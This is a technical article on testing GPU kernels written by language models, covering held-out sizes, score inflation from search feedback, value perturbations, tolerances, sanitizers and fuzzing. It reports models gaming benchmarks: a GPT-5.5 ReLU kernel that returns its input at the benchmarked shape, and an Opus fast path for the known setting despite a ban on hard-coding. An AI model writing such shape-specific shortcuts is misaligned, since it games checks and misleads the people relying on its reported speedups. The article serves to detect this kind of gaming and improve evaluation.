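The same model and task can therefore produce different faults, or none. One run for each model and task is also too few to rank the models. Gemini had none of the seven failures in Metal-Sci but four of the nine in Metal-ZK.

The results also come from one researcher and one type of chip, and each task usually had one held-out configuration. A kernel may pass there but fail at other configurations, or fail there but work at most sizes. Results may differ with other languages and prompts too. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, found that generated CUDA kernels used the same general parameters whatever size the prompt stated, and did worse at uncommon sizes.

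### How feedback can inflate a score

Gallego also proves a limit on how far a search can raise a kernel's measured score without improving its true average. The proof uses a simplified model in which the measured score is the average over N test instances, drawn independently at random from all uses of the kernel. The search receives k bits of feedback in total, for example one bit per round for "better" or "not better".

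There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, so the search can reach only about 2ᵏ different kernels. Each kernel's average over N measured instances differs from its true average by chance, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The luckiest of about 2ᵏ averages is too high by roughly √k times that amount, so the possible inflation grows as √(k/N). It doubles with four times as much feedback and halves with four times as many instances.

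If scores range over an interval of width B, then with 95% probability the inflation is at most

B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For ten rounds with one bit each and N = 3, the number of known configurations in Gallego's tasks, this gives 1.33B. On a scale from 0 to 100 that is 133 points, more than the whole scale, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing the limit to 10 points would take about 530 instances. Gallego's loop returns detailed timings, estimated in the paper at 1,920 bits over ten rounds, and with that much feedback a 10-point limit would take about 67,000 instances.

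A second result shows that a search can inflate the measured score by roughly this much. Suppose a test set has 48 instances from 12 groups of sizes, all equally common in real use. By chance, it contains six instances from group 1 and two from group 2. A kernel scores 50 on every instance, and the search changes it to score 100 on group 1 and 0 on group 2. The true average is still 50, but the measured average rises by (6 − 2) × 50/48, or about 4 points.

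One comparison shows which of two groups is more common in the test set. Comparing all six pairs takes six bits of feedback and adds about 14 points on average in Gallego's simulation, though the proof guarantees only 3.

This strategy requires a kernel that can determine which group an instance belongs to. GPU kernels often can, because they take the size as an argument. The model's other main assumption is that instances are drawn independently at random. This doesn't hold for Gallego's tasks, which use three configurations chosen by hand, so the formula doesn't predict the 30% failure rate.

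Gallego calls such inflation inevitable, but the proof shows only that some search strategy can produce it. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument, assuming two standard inequalities.

### Choosing a held-out size

A held-out size should be hard to guess from the known ones. The lattice tests used widths of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two, so GPT-5.5's branches for powers of two didn't cover them. Gallego proves that if the size comes from a large range in which no single value is likely, a kernel can gain very little from branches for a few exact sizes.

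That result doesn't cover branches on ranges or broad properties, such as "N is at most 128" or "N is a multiple of 32". Random sizes between 1 and 128 would never test how a kernel with the first branch behaves above 128. The held-out sizes should therefore include some larger than the largest known size and some that aren't multiples of numbers like 32. In Metal-Sci, only the 129-wide plasma grid isn't a multiple of 8, so the experiments provide little evidence about missing bounds checks or misaligned loads.

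The held-out test should measure speed as well as correctness. All nine type A kernels gave correct outputs, but eight were slower than the kernel they replaced. The extra measurement takes only seconds of GPU time per task in Metal-Sci.

Prompt instructions are not enough to prevent a kernel from being tuned to a known setting. The sumcheck task description forbade hard-coding settings. Opus's first kernel read the setting at run time, but used a fast path when the value was 2. Its speedup was 8.14 in the known setting and 0.90 in the held-out one.

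Searching the code for comparisons with particular sizes finds many such branches before any test is run, but it would not have found the polynomial routine that ran out of registers. Gallego also recommends checking that the prompt doesn't reveal the held-out configuration. He further recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the overall rate, so readers can tell a wrong answer from a kernel that had no room to improve.

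The held-out size also has to stay out of the search. If a developer runs the search 20 times and keeps the kernel that does best at the held-out size, that size has become part of the tuning, and the developer needs a new size to test whether the gain carries over.

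## KernelBench-Verified and the case for testing only the stated size

Gallego counted a slowdown at an unseen size against the kernel. Researchers at Meta and Stanford take nearly the opposite view in *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of KernelBench published in July 2026. They test each kernel on new input values but keep the original shapes, because they consider writing a kernel for known sizes legitimate engineering.

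In May 2026, KernelBench-Verified gave KernelBench's usual prompt to seven language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote five separate kernels per task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. The results therefore don't cover later models or systems that revise their kernels after each test.

### Four sets of values

The tests run every kernel on the task's ordinary inputs, which usually lie between 0 and 1, and on three altered copies.

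| Input values | Errors they can expose |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the inputs |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Mistakes near zero, such as dividing by a tiny variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that works only on positive numbers |

A kernel must match the reference on all four, with both tolerances at 0.001 in fp32. Only the original values count for timing.

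Negative inputs exposed the most failures, but the tripled and reduced inputs exposed different ones. For example, a normalisation kernel by GPT-5.5 passed on ordinary inputs, but its largest error was 0.24 on the tripled inputs and 0.09 on the reduced ones. The researchers attribute these errors to its variance formula, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

### A faster baseline

The second change is to the baseline for measuring speed. By default, KernelBench's PyTorch baseline multiplies fp32 matrices at full precision. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, one setting lets PyTorch use Tensor Cores and the TF32 format for these multiplications. TF32 has the same range as fp32 but fewer significant digits, and it can make large matrix products up to eight times as fast. A generated program could therefore beat the old baseline easily by turning this setting on and calling cuBLAS, without any new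 matrix-multiplication code.

GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 with the old baseline and the ordinary test to 0.88 with TF32 and all four sets of values, so its kernels typically took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The other six models did worse.

The new baseline caused most of the fall. On Level 2, where many tasks include a matrix product or a convolution, it lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new values then lowered it to 0.85. The new values had more effect on Level 1, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

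The 0.88 is the right figure for someone who accepts TF32's lower precision. A program that needs full fp32 precision would leave TF32 off, so the old baseline is fairer for it. The result also depends on the dtype. In bf16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, *KernelBench-Verified* reports a speedup of 1.63 for GPT-5.5 on Level 2. Even against the TF32 baseline, GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of all tasks.

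These averages include only correct kernels, so a stricter correctness test can raise them. With tolerances of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 tasks falls from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup on that level rises from 0.90 to 1.25 because most of the kernels that fail the stricter test are slow.

### A loop of exactly 64 steps

The researchers defend fixed shapes with a Level 2 task that starts with a convolution producing 64 channels. The task then normalises the channels, applies two activation functions and adds the convolution's output back in. It ends with LogSumExp, the logarithm of the sum of the channels' exponentials. GPT-5.5 combined the steps after the convolution into a single pass, with a loop like this in each thread:

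```
for c = 0 to 63:
    if c ≥ C: stop          C is the actual number of channels
    process channel c
```

Because 64 is a constant, the compiler can unroll the loop, writing out its body 64 times instead of jumping back after each step. The GPU then runs fewer instructions to manage the loop and can overlap the work on different channels. The constant also fixes how much storage the code needs, which helps the compiler keep intermediate values in registers instead of slower memory. If the number of channels weren't fixed at compile time, the compiler could unroll only a few steps at a time.

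The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but that figure includes the gain from combining several operations. *KernelBench-Verified* gives no timing for the same kernel with a variable loop length, so we can't tell how much the constant loop length contributed. In CUDA-L2, choosing a tile height for one shape improved performance by about 15%, which is more direct evidence that specialisation helps.

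With fewer than 64 channels, the loop stops early and the answer is still correct. But with 128, the kernel ignores the last 64 and reports no error. If all the channels hold similar values, LogSumExp is then too low by about ln 2 (0.69), which would be easy to overlook.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reviewed this kernel in an audit of 453 kernels that had passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. Both labeled it a hack because it fails above 64 channels. The researchers rejected that label because the task has exactly 64 channels.

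KernelBench-Verified also accepted a kernel for a vision transformer whose dot products stop after 128 terms. The task sets the width to 128, but the reference program's own default is 512. Someone who replaced that program with the kernel and kept the default width would get wrong answers.

### The ReLU kernel that returned its input

One of GPT-5.5's kernels also depends on the shape, but for a much worse reason. Its task is to apply ReLU to an array of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, all between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. The generated code amounts to this:

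```
if x has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns:  return x
otherwise:                                run a correct ReLU kernel
```

Under the ordinary test, this kernel ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch, the largest speedup in the study. Replacing one speedup of 374 with 1 among 100 tasks lowers the geometric mean by about 6%, so this kernel alone could explain over a third of the drop that the new values caused on Level 1.

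| | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **4,096 × 393,216** | Correct | Wrong |
| **Any other shape** | Correct | Correct |

A test that varies only the shape can't find the fault, because every new shape runs the correct code. Negative inputs at the original shape reveal it. A test with many sizes should therefore include the size named in the prompt and try several kinds of values there.

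The timing was also suspicious. Reading and writing the array moves 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the study's H200 GPU, whose memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second. PyTorch's ReLU does little besides move this data, so a kernel that did the same work couldn't be hundreds of times faster.

### A bug that new values missed

The audit also found a mistake that a change of shape would probably have exposed. The task computes a hinge loss, the average of max(0, 1 − p·t), from 32,768 by 32,768 predictions p and 32,768 targets t. Each target is 1 or −1 and applies to one column of predictions. Kimi K2.6's kernel applies each target to a row instead.

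The kernel passed on all four sets of values because the answer is an average of about a billion terms. For n by n predictions drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mistake typically changes the average by about 0.4/n. That is about 0.00001 at the tested size, far below the tolerance. At n = 32 it would be about 0.013, and most tests would catch it. With 64 rows and 32 columns, the kernel would also read past the end of the list of targets.

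The researchers removed the sizes and the input code from this task's prompt and generated a new kernel, which applied the targets correctly. They did the same for three other tasks. Hiding the sizes stops a model from exploiting them, but also from specialising for them. The original error in this task looks like an ordinary indexing mistake, so a second attempt with the same prompt might also have fixed it.

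### Refusing or redirecting other shapes

Specialisation is sound if the kernel's author states which shapes it supports and the code enforces the limit. The surrounding program can check the shape before each launch, then either stop with an error or call the original PyTorch code. For the 64-channel kernel, this takes one comparison:

```
if C = 64:   run the fast kernel
otherwise:   run the original PyTorch code
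```

The check adds almost no runtime because the fast kernel keeps its constant loop length. The ReLU kernel already has such a check, and its code for other shapes is correct. But it gives wrong answers inside its own domain because it mishandles negative numbers, which a ReLU has to handle at every shape.

The code for other shapes also needs testing for speed, because it can be correct but slow, like the Fourier kernel in Gallego's experiments.

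A score at one shape can't support a claim about general code, even if the kernel reliably rejects other inputs. The 64-channel kernel has a speedup of 2.2 at 64 channels, but with the check above, the speedup would be about 1 at every other number of channels because PyTorch would run the operation instead.

### Testing a claimed class of shapes

Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, proposes that authors specify their kernels' guaranteed behavior in a form others can test. A contract states the operation, the allowed inputs, the required result, the tolerance and the reference, as well as how to run the test and what counts as a failure. The allowed inputs can include a class of shapes, such as all M, N and K divisible by 16.

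One of the twelve types of contract covers kernels claimed to work for a whole class of shapes. The tester draws shapes from that class, excluding the benchmarked ones, and the kernel's output must stay within the tolerance for every shape drawn. Veit's example for an fp32 matrix product claimed to work at any size uses random values of M, N and K, PyTorch as the reference and a relative tolerance of 0.0001.

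A failure counts only if it occurs at a size the kernel is stated to support. If a kernel with 32 by 32 tiles is specified only for multiples of 16, it may reject size 1000 but has to work at 1008, which is 63 × 16 and leaves a tile half full. If it is specified only for multiples of 32, neither size is a fair test.

Random shapes expose some defects much more easily than others. If M, N and K are each drawn at random from 1 to 4,096, only one draw in 32,768 has all three divisible by 32, so almost any draw could expose a missing bounds check. But only one draw in 64 has K at or below 64, and only one in 4,096 has M equal to 1, so testers have to add such sizes deliberately.

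Veit's contract for FlashAttention-3, an attention kernel, allows a head dimension of 64, 128 or 256 and requires an error for anything else. The test tries each allowed value and its two neighbours, such as 63, 64 and 65. Veit's example of a violation is a kernel that accepts 96 and returns wrong numbers. The test could miss this violation because it never tries 96.

Veit also requires a check on the test itself. Each contract needs a correct kernel that passes and a faulty one that passes basic tests but fails the contract. If the contract covers a class of shapes, the faulty kernel could have a correct code path for the benchmarked shapes and a broken one for the rest. A test that accepts this kernel is too weak.

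The paper doesn't report running such a test on a collection of kernels, so it doesn't show how many would fail. It uses the AI CUDA Engineer as a case study, but testing on new shapes would catch only some of that system's faults.

Veit does measure another method, which checks each matrix product as a program computes it. If C = AB, then Cx must equal A(Bx) for any vector x. Computing both sides takes about 6n² operations for n by n matrices, compared with 2n³ for the product itself. With ten random vectors on an H100, the check added 185% to the running time at n = 1,024, 8.1% at 4,096 and 1.1% at 16,384. It can therefore cover large shapes that nobody tested in advance, but it slows small ones too much and misses errors below its tolerance.

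### Shapes from real workloads

Another way to choose shapes is to record the ones that programs actually use. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) ran the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a collection of chat prompts and recorded the inputs to their kernels. Removing near-duplicates left 1,600 inputs for 41 kernel definitions, an average of 39 each.

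Each definition marks every dimension as constant or variable. For one matrix product in the set, N and K are always 4,096, while M depends on the workload. A kernel can specialise for N and K, which the model fixes, but it has to handle many values of M. GPT-5's Triton kernel for this product times four tile configurations and chooses one according to M.

KernelBench's fast_p metric counts tasks, but Xing and colleagues count recorded inputs, so a kernel that is correct and fast on only half of its inputs gets half the credit. Their public leaderboard also uses hidden inputs.

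Of 32 correctness errors, 30 were compilation errors, which had nothing to do with shape. The other two were runtime or numerical errors. The numerical errors came mainly from wrong padding calculations at large sizes, so a test at a single small size would miss them.

The correctness rule for low-precision formats could let errors at the edges through, because it accepts a kernel if a set share of the outputs, for example 95%, is within the tolerance. At size 1000, the earlier kernel that rounded its tile count down left 15,936 of a million outputs unwritten, or 1.6%, so a low-precision version with the same fault could pass.

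Xing and colleagues also built a dispatcher that chooses among tested kernels at runtime. It looks up the input's shape and other features in a table and calls the fastest kernel recorded for them, with the original operation as a fallback. Each lookup takes 1 to 2 microseconds. This gives a specialised kernel the redirection it needs, as long as the dispatcher sends it only inputs it can handle.

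*K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used 152 of these recorded workloads, covering four types of kernel, both to guide its search and to score the results. The scores therefore don't show whether the gains carry over to new shapes.

The results for individual workloads are still useful. On one attention task, K-Search averaged 76.0, on a scale where 100 matches the expert-written FlashInfer library, while two rival search systems averaged 44.2 and 27.7. But K-Search's best kernel lost to the rivals' kernels on 20 workloads with small batches, 16 of them with a batch of one. The kernel splits each sequence among several thread blocks, and Cao and colleagues attribute the losses to the overhead of coordinating those blocks. A service that handles one request at a time might therefore be better off with a kernel that has a lower average score.

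Meta PyTorch's *BackendBench* checks correctness with two existing test suites for PyTorch operations, which include edge cases, and measures speed at shapes recorded from 155 real models. The dataset also lists how often each input appeared and in which models, so a tester can give common shapes more weight. The format can also record strides, so the tests can include inputs that aren't stored in row-major order.

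BackendBench leaves artificial inputs such as very large arrays out of its speed tests, according to its dataset description. That is sensible for measuring typical speed, but it means those tests can't reveal an overflow in a 32-bit index.

Any recording will miss some rare shapes. If a shape occurs once in a million calls, a recording of 10,000 calls has about a 1% chance of including it, but a service that makes ten million calls a day would run it about ten times a day. Recordings of chat conversations with default settings may also lack empty batches, unusually long documents and the layer widths of newer models. Removing near-duplicates can discard awkward sizes too, because a batch of 129 is almost the same size as a batch of 128 but may run different code. Recorded shapes are a good basis for measuring speed, but a correctness test also needs sizes chosen based on the kernel's declared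 domain and its code.

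## A test suite for one matrix-multiplication kernel

Suppose a model has written a matrix-multiplication kernel with output tiles of 128 by 128, which steps along K in pieces of 32. The prompt declared this domain:

- M, N and K can each be any whole number from 0 to 65,536, as long as the arrays fit in memory.
- The inputs, the running totals and the output are all fp32, and the inputs are finite.
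- A and B can have any strides and can start anywhere in a larger array. C is in row order, possibly with a gap after each row.
- For anything else, such as fp64 arrays or matrices whose inner dimensions differ, the kernel stops with an error.

The domain contains about 280 trillion shapes. A few hundred tests can still find most of the defects described earlier if they run different parts of the kernel's code.

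### Values for M, N and K

| Dimension | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M and N | 1, 3 | One tile, almost empty |
| M and N | 127, 128, 129 | Just below, at and above one tile |
| M and N | 256, 257 | Two full tiles, then one element more |
| K | 1, 31, 32, 33 | The same for the steps along K |
| K | 64, 96, 97 | Two steps, three, and three plus one element, for kernels that load tiles in advance |
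| All | 1000, 1004, 1009 | Divisible by 8, divisible only by 4, and prime |
| M and N | 4,096 | Many tiles |
| K | 16,384 | A long sum |

1009 is prime, so any tile width or vector length the model might choose between 2 and 1008 leaves a remainder. The list mixes small and large values because exposing the planted softmax and attention bugs took different ones.

Each dimension has 11 values, which gives 11³ = 1,331 shapes. Four memory layouts for A and four for B, described below, bring the full grid to 21,296 tests. Most of the defects described earlier depend on one dimension or on a relation between two, so a much smaller suite is enough if every pair of values occurs in some test.

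For this grid, 121 tests are enough to cover every pair of values from any two dimensions. If the values of each dimension are numbered from 0 to 10, each test can combine value number i of M and value number j of N with value number (i + j) mod 11 of K, which is the remainder when i + j is divided by 11. For example, M = 129 is number 4 and N = 257 is number 6, so they are tested with K = 16,384, which is number 10. Each value of K is then tested once with every value of M and once with every value of N. A smaller set would miss some pairs, because M and N alone have 121.

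The layouts need no extra tests. Each test's layout for A is chosen by (i + 2j) mod 11 and its layout for B by (i + 3j) mod 11, with the 11 possible results divided among the four layouts. Because 11 is prime, every pair still occurs, such as K = 33 with a transposed B. A defect that needs one particular value in each of three dimensions is harder to find, because the suite includes only one in 11 of those triples.

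The lists of sizes exclude zero because including it would leave some pairs of sizes untested. For example, a test with M = 129, K = 33 and N = 0 has an empty output, so it would compute nothing, and no other test would combine M = 129 with K = 33. Seven separate tests cover every way of setting one or more dimensions to zero.

Three more tests check whether the kernel handles positions too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Setting M = N = 46,341 and K = 1 tests positions in the output, which takes 8.6 gigabytes, while the inputs take almost no memory. Setting N = 1 and the other two dimensions to 46,341 tests positions in A, and doing the same with M = 1 tests positions in B.

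Finally, 200 random shapes cover values that nobody thought to list. As in Sarkar's tests, the program draws K once for both matrices and stores its random seed. To choose each size, it draws u uniformly between 0 and 12 and rounds 2ᵘ down, which makes sizes from 1 to 63 as common as sizes from 64 to 4,095.

### Layouts and alignment

The four layouts for each input are a fresh array, a slice that starts partway into a larger array, a transposed matrix, and a matrix with padded rows.

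The slice usually starts one element in, 4 bytes past an aligned address. Some tests should use other offsets. An offset of two elements exposes a kernel that checks for 8-byte alignment and then uses 16-byte loads. An offset of four keeps the 16-byte alignment, so it tests the fast path on a slice.

The padded layout adds one element to each row, so at K = 1000 the rows of A start 1,001 elements apart. A kernel that checks whether K, rather than the stride, is divisible by 4 will attempt misaligned loads. Transposing A makes elements adjacent along M, so alignment depends on M instead.

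The test program puts NaN in the gaps between rows and in the memory before and after each input. If the kernel uses any of those values in a sum, the output becomes NaN. The test doesn't detect reads of that memory if the kernel later discards the values.

### Guard regions and unwritten outputs

The program also places C inside a larger array and fills the memory on both sides with a known pattern. After the kernel finishes, the program checks that the pattern is intact. These guard regions expose stray writes even when every element of C is correct.

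A tile can extend up to 127 rows and 127 columns past the edge of C, so a guard of 128·(N + 1) elements after C is long enough to catch any writes past the end of C. For N = 1009, that is 129,280 elements, or about 517 kilobytes.

Writes past the right-hand edge of C normally land in the next row, where a correct write may overwrite them. Half of the tests therefore leave a gap of 127 elements after each row and fill it with the pattern too. Stray writes then stay in the gap, so the test result no longer depends on which thread block finishes last.

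Before each run, the program fills C with NaN. PyTorch reuses old blocks of memory, as NVIDIA's *Memory Issues* explains, so an unwritten element could otherwise hold the right answer from an earlier call. At M = N = 1000, a kernel that rounds its tile counts down covers only 896 rows and columns and leaves 197,184 NaNs. The NaNs also expose a split-K kernel that adds its subtotals into C without first setting C to zero.

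Many generated kernels allocate their own output, so the tester has to call the launch code directly or replace the allocation function with one that adds the guards and the NaNs.

### What Compute Sanitizer detects

NaNs and guards can't detect an out-of-bounds read that has no effect on the output. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* guide describes four tools that monitor a program's memory accesses and barriers as it runs.

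| Tool | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| memcheck | Out-of-bounds and misaligned accesses | Accesses that land in another valid array |
| initcheck | Reads of memory that nothing has written and, as an option, memory that is never written | Out-of-bounds accesses |
| racecheck | Conflicting accesses to shared memory | Conflicts in global memory |
| synccheck | Invalid use of barriers | Memory errors |

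According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, initcheck has also been able to check shared memory since version 2025.4. This makes it suitable for the earlier kernel whose outer threads exit before copying their share of B, because the remaining threads then read shared memory that was never written. None of the tools would report a stray write into the next row of C, because the address is valid and the conflict is in global memory.

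Memcheck caught only 18 of 144 memory errors in tests built to measure it (*Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, 2026). It missed overflows that ran into a neighbouring array, and accesses to memory that the program had freed and then reused. *CuFuzz* (2026) attributes similar misses to Memcheck's method of checking for accesses to invalid memory around arrays. This method misses an access that jumps over that memory into another array, which might happen when a 32-bit position wraps around.

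These benchmarks show that a clean memcheck result is weak evidence on its own. Their errors are artificial, though, so 18 of 144 isn't the share of real bugs that memcheck would find.

Two settings help the checker catch overflows. The `--padding` option adds invalid memory after each allocation, so an overflow hits the padding before it reaches another array. It works on allocations made with CUDA's own functions, such as cudaMalloc, but adds nothing between the arrays that PyTorch cuts from one large block. The second setting, `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1`, makes PyTorch send each allocation straight to cudaMalloc. PyTorch's *Add env variable to bypass CUDACachingAllocator for debugging* describes how developers added it while looking for a memory bug that the checker had missed. They tested it by removing a kernel's output checks and confirming that the checker reported the error.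 PyTorch's *CUDA Environment Variables* (2026) still lists the setting.

The sanitizer also depends on the choice of sizes, because it can report only accesses that happen during the test run. In *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs*, Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe out-of-bounds accesses that occur only with certain inputs. Their tool analyzes the code before it runs, comparing the expressions that set an array's size with those that compute positions in it. In 20 programs, it found 45 bugs that Compute Sanitizer had missed, with no false alarms.

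### What GPU-Fuzz adds

Choosing awkward sizes by hand is practical for three dimensions but much harder for an operation such as convolution, whose padding, stride and kernel size all constrain one another. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expresses such constraints as 45 formulas for 13 operators. A constraint solver then finds parameter values that satisfy the formulas. After each solution, GPU-Fuzz picks one parameter at random and forbids its current value, which pushes the solver towards new combinations. It runs each case in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle under Compute Sanitizer.

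The search found 13 unknown bugs in these widely used libraries. Five of them corrupted memory or read outside an array without any visible error. One bug appeared in a transposed convolution with a stride of 200, a value few people would have chosen by hand. PyTorch's code stored a 64-bit element count in 32 bits before calculating how many blocks to launch.

In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz reported 26 memory errors on average, while NNSmith, a tool that generates whole neural networks, reported none. GPU-Fuzz doesn't compare outputs with a reference, so it reported no inconsistent outputs, while NNSmith reported 293. A solver could choose strides and offsets for this kernel that put the last element just past a limit, but the suite would still need a separate check of the outputs' numerical accuracy.

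### Exact tests with whole numbers

Many numerical checks need no tolerance. fp32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If the inputs are non-zero whole numbers from −8 to 8, no product exceeds 64 in magnitude, and no sum of 65,536 products exceeds 4,194,304. Every order of addition then gives the same result, so the output has to match the reference exactly at every size in the domain. Because no input is zero, a single missing product changes its sum by at least 1.

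Su and colleagues used the same idea for CUDA-L2, with zeros and ones as inputs. This approach also avoids arguments over the tolerance, which *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* calls "a debate over the number". But a kernel that silently rounds its inputs to TF32 would pass, because TF32 also represents these small numbers exactly. The suite therefore runs each shape again with ordinary fractions, and those tests need a tolerance.

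### Tolerances that grow with K

A longer sum involves more roundings. As before, u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in fp32. The classical worst-case bound for a sum of K products is

error ≤ K·u / (1 − K·u) × (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |a_K·b_K|)

It assumes all the rounding errors go in the same direction. In practice many cancel, and the error grows more like √K·u times the same sum of magnitudes. The table compares the two for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose products average 0.25.

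| | K = 64 | K = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| K·u | 0.0000038 | 0.00098 |
| √K·u | 0.00000048 | 0.0000076 |
| Sum of magnitudes | 16 | 4,096 |
| Worst-case error | 0.00006 | 4.0 |
| Error with √K growth | 0.000008 | 0.03 |

The worst-case and √K estimates differ by a factor of 8 at K = 64 and by a factor of 128 at K = 16,384. If a kernel drops the last eight products, the sum falls by about 2. At K = 16,384, that error is within the worst-case tolerance but exceeds the √K tolerance.

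The √K estimate needs a safety factor. Shi gives the underlying theorem, in which the error stays below λ√K·u times the sum of magnitudes with probability at least about 1 − 2K·e^(−λ²/2). At K = 16,384, setting λ = 7 gives a tolerance of 0.22, and the chance that rounding error exceeds it is less than one in a million for each output. KernelBench's newer fp32 rule would allow an error of 0.41 for the same output. At K = 64, the theorem gives a tolerance of about 0.00005 and KernelBench allows about 0.0017, so the fixed rule is about 30 times looser.

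The theorem assumes that rounding errors are random with an average of zero. Shi warns that this assumption fails for structured inputs such as arrays of identical values, whose errors can repeat. The worst-case bound is safer for those inputs.

A practical test computes a separate tolerance for each output. It multiplies the absolute values of A and B to get each output's sum of magnitudes, then scales that sum by λ√K·u. This requires a second matrix product but allows for cancellation, which can give an output near zero a large relative error even when the kernel is correct. If the output were fp16, the tolerance would also need to include the rounding error from storing it. Storing a value near 4,096 in fp16 can change it by 2, as much as losing eight products.

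The reference should use fp64. Shi found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs of Liger-Kernel's operations, often because the 16-bit reference was less accurate than the kernel. An fp32 reference also loses accuracy if someone has switched on TF32, which PyTorch has left off by default for matrix products since version 1.12.

AMD has proposed a tolerance formula for its own tests that takes the largest of three quantities: the rounding error of the computing format, that of the output format, and K·u for the running total. According to Shi, the formula would replace a hard-coded absolute tolerance of 100. For bf16 outputs with fp32 totals, the output's rounding error is larger than K·u until K exceeds 65,536, so in most layers the tolerance wouldn't depend on K.

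Shi's own program tracks rounding errors through each step of an operation. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed rules caught 59 to 83. It rejected none of 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. The program needs a reference that specifies where the kernel rounds, and providing one takes more work than choosing two numbers.

### Tolerances from measurements

Another way to set a tolerance is to measure a correct kernel's errors. For each operation and dtype in his calibration study, Sarkar took the largest error from each run of a correct kernel, found the 95th percentile of these values, and multiplied it by 1.5 to get the new absolute tolerance. For fp32 matrix products, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.0009.

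On seven buggy kernels that each had a correct counterpart, the new tolerances raised detection from 1,805 of 2,467 runs (73.2%) to 2,034 (82.4%). They also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the old tolerances rejected none. Detection improved most for one softmax bug in fp16, from 28% to 66%. In fp32, detection of the same bug stayed at 61%, probably because many of its runs used sizes that don't trigger it.

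A false-reject rate of 1.1% is tolerable for one test but adds up across a suite. If each of 121 tests independently had a 1.1% chance of rejecting a correct kernel, about three in four correct kernels would fail at least one test. Sarkar measured false rejects on the same runs that set the tolerances, all on one GPU model, so the rate on new runs could be higher.

The study sets one tolerance for all values of K. The longest sums largely determine this tolerance, so it is too loose for short ones. Sarkar suggests replacing it with a bound proportional to K. Another option is to divide each measured error by √K·u times the sum of magnitudes before taking the percentile. The tolerance would still be based on measured errors, but it would account for both K and the size of the inputs.

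### What passing kernels did inside models

Even a well-chosen tolerance doesn't show whether an error matters to the program that uses the kernel. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) put 1,160 generated kernels into 13 models. All the kernels had passed with tolerances of 0.0001 in fp32 or 0.01 in the 16-bit formats.

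Of 2,739 replacements, 55.28% changed at least one of the model's final outputs. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in 94.7% of cases, but 11 replacements lowered it by more than 50 points. In the worst case, the accuracy of the language model Gemma-4-E4B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 67.0% to 5.5%.

Some of the large drops came from matrix products. Two of three kernels for Gemma-4-E4B's output layer gave infinite or undefined scores on 840 of 1,000 questions in fp16, while the third changed no answers. In the image model ConvNeXT, two of three kernels for the linear layers cut accuracy by about 52 points in each of fp32, fp16 and bf16. Ordinary rounding errors would differ greatly between those formats, so a defect is a more likely cause. The study doesn't separate rounding from faults that appear only at the model's shapes or values.

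Wang and colleagues also added random errors of up to 0.01 to single operations. In Gemma-4-12B, errors in one normalisation step changed 73.6% of answers, while errors in the output layer changed none. They conclude that their results don't establish a universally safe error threshold. If the model that will use the kernel is known, the suite should include that model's matrix shapes and a run of the whole model.

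### Freivalds' check for large products

An fp64 reference becomes slow to compute for large matrices, especially on GPUs with slow fp64 arithmetic. Freivalds' check, which Veit used on running programs, avoids recomputing the product by comparing A(Bx) with Cx for a random vector x. It takes 2(KN + MK + MN) operations. At M = N = K = 16,384, that is about 1.6 billion operations, while recomputing the product takes 8.8 trillion.

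If C is right, A(Bx) and Cx are equal in exact arithmetic. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a non-zero element in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if Dx = 0. Once the other elements of x are fixed, at most one value of xⱼ makes row i of Dx zero. If each element of x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the check therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k independent vectors reduce this bound to 1/2ᵏ. *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) gives a bound of 1/q for each vector when the arithmetic is in a finite field of q elements.

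*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) draws x from a normal distribution instead. In exact arithmetic, the chance of missing an error is then zero. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when the product is correct, so the test has to accept differences up to a threshold ε. If the errors in one row of C have a root sum of squares σ, the difference in that row is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The chance that its magnitude stays below ε is 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

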